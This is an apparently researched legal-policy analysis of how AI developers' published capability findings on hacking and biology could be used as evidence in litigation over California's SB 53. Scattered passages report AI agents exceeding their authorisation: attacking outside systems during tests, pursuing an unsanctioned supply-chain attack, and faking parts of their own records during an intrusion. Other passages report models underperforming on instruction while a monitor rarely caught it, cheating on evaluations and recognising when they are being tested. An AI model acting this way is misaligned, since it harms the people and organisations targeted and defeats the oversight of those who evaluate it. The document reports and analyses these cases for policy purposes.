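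A precaution still has some value as evidence because it helps to show that a risk was foreseeable, as SB 53 requires. Precautions also delay work and cost money. On 7 August OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Separately, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. A company that accepts such delays and costs probably believes the danger is plausible, though much of the delay resulted from the intrusion rather than Astra's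 test scores.

*Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra met the Critical threshold for hacking, 25 days after the company had said it could not rule this out. In biology, OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, and 14 months later it still described that classification as a precaution. It has said that laboratory studies of how much its models help people might yet change the conclusion. A court therefore cannot tell from the phrase "cannot rule out" whether the developer will confirm the capability within weeks or remain uncertain for more than a year.

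Developers may also find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than the company liked (Anthropic, 2026). As tests become too easy to distinguish strong models from very strong ones, companies will probably take more precautions, and each precaution will be weaker evidence unless better tests accompany it.

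Anthropic's statements about its Claude Mythos models include both a demonstrated ability and a judgment about risk. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes Mythos Preview, the first of these models, as able to find severe software flaws automatically. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds cover this kind of ability, but none of the four Anthropic thresholds described above does. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of Mythos 5 and a more capable successor that its staff were already using heavily. It called the successor a noticeable improvement, but a smaller one than Mythos Preview had been.

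In the same assessment, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A state wants a court to make the same kind of inference from incidents to higher risk, but Anthropic's estimate remained low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour. It lists among its limitations that the models might have stronger covert abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. If a state quoted the raised estimate, a challenger would quote the low rating and the report's reassuring conclusions.

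Forecasts are the weakest evidence among the companies' statements, although they have sometimes been right. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology, and the next month it treated one as having reached it. In the Astra card it reported that it had begun preparing for models that cross the Critical threshold in biology, which means they could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process of making one without human intervention.

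The scores give little reason to think this is close. One test asks a model to predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, a skill that is useful in gene therapy and that OpenAI thinks indicates some dangerous design skills. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 0.529. On a test about which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra's best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75, and Sol's had been 0.43. Only a test on a human protein showed a clear gain, from 0.30 to 0.40, still well short of the 0.60 threshold. OpenAI set the thresholds for the coronavirus and human protein tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that choosing them was difficult. The forecast may still prove right, because the tests are new and narrow, but a state could not rely on it much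 yet.

The tests can also be flawed. OpenAI retired an older biology test partly because some versions of the model had worked out how many right answers each question had. The testers had left the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting the model could read.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model for six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay shows that Anthropic thought its existing protections were not good enough for this model. The delay would be stronger evidence of danger if the company published the test results that led to it.

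### What the Astra system card would prove

The cybersecurity part of the Astra card contains statements of all these kinds, and a judge would need to separate them. Its headline, that Astra "meets our Critical threshold", is a conclusion. It mainly establishes that OpenAI believes Astra meets a standard OpenAI wrote, and a judge would want to know which facts support that belief.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack widely used software in a laboratory. The experts could supervise it for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the software's source code, ordinary research tools, access to the web and up to 64 assistant agents. After 29 hours it found a way to break out of a web browser's protections and run its own commands on the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of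 the defences in the public release. They asked Astra to attack the public release, and it succeeded 12 hours later. In a separate test on an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

A court could treat these measured results much as it would treat a crash test. They show that the model has the ability and used it without human direction, which is one of the things SB 53's clause on cyberattacks requires. OpenAI does not name the products, so a challenger could not repeat the tests, but it reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who could in principle confirm them.

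A challenger would focus on the gap between these results and the headline claim. The threshold requires exploits in "many" well-defended systems, but the card describes only two of the expert-led attacks in detail. Irregular, an outside company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The attack on the operating system also had to start from a user's account. OpenAI can point to much other evidence, but it describes the ability more broadly than any single experiment demonstrates.

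Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because the model had probably read about some of the flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published one and used that. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence that Astra can attack software nobody has yet broken. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than Sol. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws during this test, which it could not have remembered from its training.

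OpenAI lists the catastrophic scenarios its safeguards are designed to prevent, but it does not report that Astra could cause any of them. They include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system "with multibillion-dollar consequences", which would exceed SB 53's billion-dollar threshold. A state's lawyers are likely to want to cite the list. It is evidence that a leading developer takes such harm seriously enough to plan for it, but not of how likely the harm is, and a state that presented it as a finding would damage its credibility.

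The conclusion on biology is weaker than the one on hacking. Astra beat the expert marks on three tests, but OpenAI thinks two of them may have become too easy to be informative. On the third, a virology test, Astra scored well above the experts' average of 22.1%. A court could accept that Astra answers difficult laboratory questions better than most specialists. It would need more evidence, such as a laboratory study with a control group, to find that a novice with Astra is more likely to make a pathogen.

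OpenAI's determination that its safeguards are sufficient for a public launch is the sentence most useful to a challenger of SB 53. The law concerns risk, while a capability finding concerns what a model can do with its safeguards off. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. About one in 12 still got through, although the company has further layers of protection, including software that screens conversations. A developer could argue that the finding and the safeguards together show that the industry has already controlled the danger.

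A state can reply that the safeguards exist because of the finding, and that a law requiring developers to assess and disclose such dangers helps ensure that others do the same. That reply is stronger for Astra's hacking than for biology. OpenAI has demonstrated the ability, and a similar ability without safeguards did real damage to Hugging Face in July, although Astra was not involved. Neither the experiments nor the intrusion shows a loss on the scale the statute describes. Together they reasonably support the kind of forecast the Court accepted in *Turner II*, but they show only the mechanism, and the final harm must still be inferred.

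### The government's own finding in June 2026

The federal government has also acted on the premise that a model was too dangerous to sell, but it did not explain why. States could have used such an explanation. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre notes that the order was voluntary on paper, and Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required a licence without authority from Congress.

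Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Both returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, though in practice Americans lost access too.

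The government does not appear to have published any evidence for this. Public accounts give little more than a general motive, such as the "security fears" mentioned in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). They cite no test result, incident or expert assessment released by the Commerce Department, and they don't explain what had changed by 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expresses doubt that the model seriously frightened officials, and suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over limits on the military's use of Claude. Officials may have had good classified reasons, but nobody outside the government can check them.

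The withdrawal would give a state defending SB 53 only weak evidence that even an administration hostile to AI regulation saw a real danger. Without stated reasons, it is only a conclusion, much like the affidavit Florida unsuccessfully relied on in *Edenfield*, and a challenger could easily reply by citing Transformer's suspicion. In the TikTok case, the government at least explained in public whom it feared and why, but in June 2026 it gave no comparable account of what Fable 5 could do or who would use it.

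Later practice has not filled the gap. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, The Information reported. If the government has been testing models before release, its results could be the best evidence available to a state, because they would not come from the company selling the product. For now, a state has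 to rely on what developers choose to publish.

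## Where outside tests agree and disagree with developers

Government testers, academics and independent researchers have checked several of developers' findings about their own models. Their results largely support what OpenAI and Anthropic reported about hacking. In biology, written tests suggest that AI helps novices a lot, but the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear benefit. Outside testers also judged one Chinese company's model to be about six months further behind the leading models than the company's own figures implied.

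### OpenAI's finding about Astra

The most direct check on OpenAI's claim that its Astra models meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking came on 1 December 2026 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had built a simulated company network named Zero Energy, its hardest so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

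| Model | Runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

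The test conditions are open to challenge. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also needed OpenAI's cooperation to get the pre-release version it tested, although it designed and scored the test itself.

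Zero Energy had no defenders, so it did not test evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with Sol on evasion and two other groups of tasks. Average success rose from 94% with Sol to 100% with Astra on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion it barely changed, from 51% to 52%. Irregular still judged that attackers using Astra could pose a "meaningful risk to real-world systems".

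OpenAI's threshold refers to many well-defended real-world systems. The outside evidence therefore confirms that Astra can attack a well-secured network without human help, but not that it could do so while competent defenders were trying to stop it.

### Anthropic's claims about Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a "leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sceptics suspected hype, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable and its release had caused no disaster.

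Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI found two reasons why observers had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly. Others had relied on tests that both models had nearly maxed out. On AISI's expert-level tasks, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

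Harder tests showed a difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *ExploitGym*, an academic benchmark published in May 2026, gave AI agents real software flaws and two hours to turn each into a working attack. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%), and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%).

Those percentages understate the models' ability because some of the flaws cannot produce the required result. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% can, which leaves about 584 solvable tasks. Mythos Preview solved 27% of those and GPT-5.5 solved 21%. But the percentages overstate what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers had turned off the standard defences that protect most computers. With those defences on, success rates fell substantially, though not to zero.

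AISI's tests on two simulated networks showed a similar gap. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the second network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws has less support. 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations searching their own code, and a bigger search would find more flaws even with an older model. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities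 "aren't just 'hype'", but left open how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

Epoch AI's check is not fully independent because its index includes scores that OpenAI and Anthropic reported for their own models. But most of the gain it found came from four tests, and outsiders built three of them.

### Claims by Chinese developers

According to DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 model performed about as well as American models that were about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, including unpublished ones, and judged V4 similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so unpublished tests are usually a better guide to how it will handle new problems.

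CAISI is not neutral, however. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the renamed centre's official page, lists ensuring US dominance of international standards among its tasks. DeepSeek could argue that this gives the centre a reason to rank Chinese models low. AISI's results weaken that argument, since AISI found DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable on hacking tasks to an American model released five months earlier. That gap is smaller than CAISI's estimate but larger than DeepSeek's, although AISI tested only hacking, while CAISI also tested software engineering, science and mathematics.

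Outside testers sometimes support Chinese developers' claims about their models. Z.ai called its GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks, and CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out in June 2026.

The two governments also tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned release as a downloadable model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting it. The testers thought K3 could therefore attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

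A state could cite this result against a developer who argues that the industry already protects the public. OpenAI's safeguards don't protect the public from a rival's model that lacks them, and AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But K3's score is evidence of a danger to poorly protected businesses, which is much less severe than the harm SB 53 describes.

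### Agents that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. Something similar has since happened at AISI, a government laboratory, which disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation. In October 2026, AISI published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software or suppliers it relies on. In September, it had reported that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

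These findings bear on the argument that the Hugging Face intrusion was one careless company's mistake. AISI had the same kind of trouble, though it does not sell models or race to release them. It may also have been careless, and it has since tightened the security of its tests. Even so, a state could now cite an incident that a public body discovered and reported itself, which avoids the suspicion that a company shaped the account.

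### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In Anthropic's 2025 trial, Claude Opus 4 helped people write much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Two outside studies in 2026 used the same basic design, giving some novices AI and others only the internet, but got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience but little biology did longer computer tasks. Across eight sets of tasks, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it.

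*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, they had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together model part of the work of building a virus. Those with AI did no better at completing the whole workflow than those without it.

| Study | What participants did | Result with AI | Result without AI | Ratio and 95% interval |
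|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Written and computer tasks | | | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Whole laboratory workflow | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished | About 0.8 (0.2 to 2.8) |
| The same laboratory trial | A typical single task | | | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The ratio for the whole workflow is a rough calculation from the counts of people who finished it, 4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without. So few people finished that the data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by four-fifths to nearly tripling it, so the trial does not prove that AI gives no help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but chance could explain that gap too.

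Written tests and laboratory trials can disagree for several reasons. A written test measures whether answers are right, while laboratory work also depends on manual skill and noticing when something has gone wrong. Novices may also fail to get the best out of a model. In the study of written and computer tasks, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps a novice. Finally, a laboratory workflow has many steps, and help with most of them is no use to someone who fails at one the model cannot fix.

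The laboratory trial, by contrast, is dated. Its participants used models from the summer of 2025, well before OpenAI reported that Astra beat experts on some written laboratory tests. No published laboratory trial appears to cover models as capable as Astra, so the most important question about OpenAI's biology finding is still open.

The industry also paid for part of the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers set up. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their plan before participants began, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure afterwards.

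Researchers have not agreed on how to run such trials. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of them and identified methodological problems at every stage. They suggest remedies including standard libraries of tasks, which would make trials easier to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a first draft of official American guidance, published on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February. Until there is a standard, each side in a lawsuit can hire an expert to say that the other's trial measured the wrong thing.

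### Why a developer's result can be too low

Testers often underestimate a model because they stop too early. AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this limit understates their ability. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. On its simulated networks, performance was probably still improving at 100 million tokens.

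Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. Mythos Preview completed AISI's second network only after the institute received a newer version of the model. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore publish a finding that is already out of date.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. AISI had taken some steps to prevent this. The experiment does not show that an agent would behave differently once it knew who was testing it.

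In OpenAI's own experiment, Astra could underperform when told to, and a monitor rarely caught it. Nobody has shown a frontier model combining these abilities of its own accord to hide a dangerous skill. If one did, its developer would publish a reassuring result in good faith, and an outside tester using similar methods might well confirm it.

### Why a developer's result can be too high

A model can earn a high score without having the ability being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Unless testers read the records of what the model did, they may count a shortcut as a success. The problem affects outside tests as much as developers' own, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence if neither checked for cheating.

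Scores also rise when a model has seen the material before, as OpenAI suspected had happened with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months. On another benchmark, ExploitGym, it scored 42.4%, more than twice the share Mythos Preview solved if OpenAI counted all 898 tasks, so the lower figures do not undermine the finding that Astra's ability grew quickly.

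Companies can also profit from impressive results. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public to $65 billion by 17 July 2026, a month after it released GLM-5.2. Nothing shows that the model's published scores caused the rise, but a company in that position has an obvious reason to publish good scores.

Publicity is a less convincing explanation for findings of danger, because they can delay a product and attract regulators. But announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its skill, so Anthropic's sceptics had a fair reason to ask for outside evidence, which they got for the model's ability to exploit flaws.

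### Dangers that developers leave out

Outside tests can check only for dangers that someone has thought to test for. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined what developers leave out of model cards, the short documents that accompany models on Hugging Face. Of nearly 460,000 cards, only 64,116, about 14%, had a section on risks. The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from those cards and reduced them to 2,863 distinct entries.

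Rao and colleagues then compared the entries with risks listed by researchers in an MIT collection and with real events in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias, and researchers about broader effects on society. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the real incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms depend on how people behave, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and harder for developers.

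The study provides little evidence about catastrophe. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so most of the cards are unrelated to the companies that SB 53 regulates, and the prominence of fraud in the database partly reflects what journalists report. But if a developer argues that a danger cannot be serious because no developer lists it, a state can use the study to reply that developers as a group have overlooked one of the most common harms.

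### Corroborated, contradicted and untested findings

| Developer's finding | Outside evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra can carry out serious attacks without human help | AISI's Zero Energy and Irregular's tests | Corroborated in simulations, without active defenders |
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is far better at exploiting flaws | Epoch AI, *ExploitGym* and AISI's networks | Corroborated |
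| Anthropic: Mythos Preview is far better at finding flaws | Epoch AI's review | Unclear, because spending rose too |
| DeepSeek: V4 matches models about two months old | CAISI's tests, and AISI's on hacking | Contradicted |
| Anthropic: AI helps people produce better plans for a biological weapon | The 2026 trial of written and computer tasks | Corroborated for related tasks on paper |
| OpenAI: Astra should count as able to help novices make a pathogen | The laboratory trial of 2025 models | Untested for current models |
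| OpenAI: Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release | Zero Energy ran with safeguards off | Untested by that result |

The gaps in outside evidence affect companies as well as states. A company that relies on OpenAI's judgment about its safeguards asks the court to accept an assessment that the Zero Energy test did not cover. Anthropic's conclusion that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models is even harder to check, because a model that could hide its aims from Anthropic might also hide them from AISI.

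## A developer's own findings in court

Outside testers have confirmed some of what OpenAI and Anthropic report about their models, but lawyers will usually begin with the companies' own statements. How useful those statements are depends on who is suing. When a state or an injured person sues a developer, its statements are almost automatically admissible against it. If a company instead sues to block a safety law, the judge asks whether the legislature could reasonably rely on what developers had published. A statement that badly hurts a developer in a suit against it may count for little in a challenge to a law, especially if a different company brings the challenge.

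### How a finding becomes evidence

The main obstacle is the hearsay rule, which generally bars a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that what it says is true. OpenAI's system card for Astra consists of such statements, and nobody made them under oath or subject to cross-examination.

This obstacle disappears in a lawsuit against OpenAI, because federal rules do not treat a party's own words as hearsay when its opponent offers them as evidence. The rule covers opinions, statements by people without first-hand knowledge, and statements that did not hurt the company when it published them. The card's conclusion that Astra "meets our Critical threshold" would therefore be admissible against OpenAI, even though it is a judgment by managers who may not have run any of the tests.

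California's Evidence Code covers only statements by people the company authorised to speak on the subject, usually senior staff, while the federal rule also covers statements by ordinary employees about their own work. The difference matters this year because California's attorney general and a group of nonprofits have both sued developers in the state's courts.

Only OpenAI's opponents can use the exception, so OpenAI cannot rely on it to prove with its own card that its safeguards work. But if a state quotes one sentence, OpenAI can insist that the judge also hear whatever else in the document is needed to understand that sentence fairly. If a state quotes "Critical", OpenAI will probably reply that it judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

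If the author of the document is not the state's opponent, the state needs another route:

| Route | What it lets in | Its limit for a system card |
|---|---|---|
| Business records | Records that staff kept at the time as a routine part of their work | Fits test logs better than a public announcement |
| Expert testimony | An expert's opinion, even if it draws on reports that are not admissible themselves | The expert usually cannot just read the report to a jury |
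| Judicial notice | Facts that nobody can reasonably dispute | Covers the fact that OpenAI published a finding, but not whether the finding is right |
| Public records | Factual findings from an official investigation | Covers a government tester but not a developer |

Raw test records may be easier to admit as evidence than the polished report. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a railway's accident report as a business record because such reports were mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. A challenger could similarly argue that a system card is not a business record because the company writes it partly for publicity. Logs that software produces automatically may not be hearsay because the rule concerns statements by people, and the same reasoning could extend to messages that AI agents leave for one another. That would not make the messages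 reliable, since agents in the Hugging Face intrusion faked parts of their own records.

None of these rules binds a legislature. The state can later offer the documents in court to show what lawmakers read, and that use is not hearsay. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), a case about zoning for adult cinemas, the Supreme Court let a city rely on another city's experience as long as it reasonably believed the evidence was relevant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Alameda Books* (2002), four justices added that if a challenger casts doubt on such evidence, the city must supply more. Both cases concerned where businesses could operate, and a court may be less lenient towards a law that compels a company to speak.

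Legislators can also reasonably rely only on evidence that was available when they passed the law. When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, its legislators could have read that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and that OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, but both were precautions. They could not have read about Astra. The state would have to introduce that finding as evidence in the lawsuit. The evidence rules are looser early in a case, when federal judges may consider hearsay in deciding whether to suspend a law.

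### Rivals and trade groups

The companies that have published the most alarming findings are unlikely to challenge SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the law, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen it. A trade association or xAI is a more likely plaintiff. xAI has already sued California and Minnesota over other AI laws.

If xAI sued, OpenAI's finding about Astra would be an outsider's statement, and the hearsay rule would apply in full. The same would be true if a trade group sued, even one with OpenAI as a member, because joining an association does not authorise a company to speak for it. The state could subpoena OpenAI's staff to testify, which avoids the hearsay problem but takes time and may meet resistance. It could also call an expert who relies on the card, or offer test results from a government body such as CAISI. A court could admit an official finding against any company, even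 one that did not build the model.

The one established way to use one company's private papers against another is to prove that the two conspired. A statement that one conspirator makes to advance the plan can be used as evidence against the others. No public evidence suggests that AI developers have conspired to hide the dangers of their models, and several have described those dangers publicly.

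Astra's hacking skills are also not direct evidence of what xAI's Grok can do. In outside tests, AISI found that two leading open models trailed the leader at hacking by only a few months. If rivals generally trail by that little, a finding about the leader's model in September is a fair forecast of what other companies' models will be able to do by the following spring. A state would need an expert to make that argument, and xAI could answer with tests of its own.

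### How much weight a finding deserves

Judges tend to believe a statement that hurts the person making it, since few people invent facts that cost them money or could get them sued. A hearsay exception rests on this idea, but it applies only when the speaker cannot testify, so it will seldom help with a company whose staff are available. The idea is still useful for sorting what developers publish by whether it hurts them.

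OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff missed before the Hugging Face intrusion is about as damaging to the company as a corporate statement can be, and a state can rely on it heavily. The announcement that Astra met the Critical threshold is harder to weigh, because it hurt OpenAI but also advertised the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes Business Insider writer Pranav Dixit's cynical reading that OpenAI gets to call its unreleased models frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, has himself linked the danger to the commercial case for powerful models. He warned of persistent attacks by AI systems, many of them running on open models, and said "you're going to need to have really superior models to fend them off".

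A court can weigh a company's statement by asking whether the company would have published it if it were false. OpenAI told the software's maintainers about the flaws Astra had exploited, so an invented result would have been easy to expose. A company runs no such risk when it makes a general remark that AI could transform or destroy civilisation, so a court should give that remark much less weight.

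In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about a company's statements to investors, the Supreme Court reasoned that a sincere opinion mainly shows what the speaker believes, but can also imply that the speaker looked into the matter properly. By the same logic, OpenAI's hedged statement that "we cannot rule out" an ability is good evidence that it was worried and had done some testing, but not that the model had the ability.

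### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI, as quoted by The Next Web, defined these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it.

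Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI's conduct over the bill, welcomed the request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. He is right that it helps with legislators. In court, the request would nearly defeat any later argument by OpenAI that the danger is imaginary, but in a case against xAI it would only be a competitor's opinion about policy.

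It would be more useful as evidence about burden. OpenAI was in effect saying that a developer can monitor models during training, which makes it hard for others to call such a duty impossible. But a challenger would certainly repeat the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

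In the same article, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said the new requirements could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would have to spend heavily on staff and monitoring technology. OpenAI made much the same point while lobbying for fewer state rules in 2025, when it wrote to Newsom that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura also said the protections might be necessary even if they created a moat.

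The charge has limited force against SB 53 as it stands because the law's heaviest duties fall only on large developers. It would be stronger against an amendment that required everyone above the computing threshold to monitor models in training. Even then, a supporter's motive is not the legislature's, as Judge Bernal's treatment of a supporter's testimony in the training-data case suggests.

### Tobacco, a cold remedy and Instagram

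The best-known case to use an industry's own papers as evidence is *United States v. Philip Morris*. The Justice Department sued the main cigarette companies for fraud under a federal racketeering law. In 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She relied heavily on internal documents. A 1969 Brown & Williamson memo described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product." An appeals court upheld most of the decision in 2009.

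By then the government used the companies' files mainly to show that executives knew smoking kills while publicly denying it, with little need for them to prove the harm itself. This use of the files is a strong precedent for a state that accuses a developer of misleading people. It is a weaker one for a state defending a law, because a company's guilty knowledge is not part of the First Amendment tests. AI companies are also in nearly the opposite position from the tobacco companies, since their most quotable statements about danger are public. Anyone alleging deceit therefore has to find some other gap between what the AI companies knew and what they said.

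*Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001) is closer to a challenge to an AI law. Tobacco companies sued Massachusetts over its limits on advertising, and the Supreme Court applied *Central Hudson* to the rules on cigars and smokeless tobacco. The justices made little visible use of company documents and relied mostly on findings by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Cancer Institute and on outside studies of how advertising affects young people. The FDA had drawn on industry files in its own proceedings, so some of that evidence may have reached the Court indirectly.

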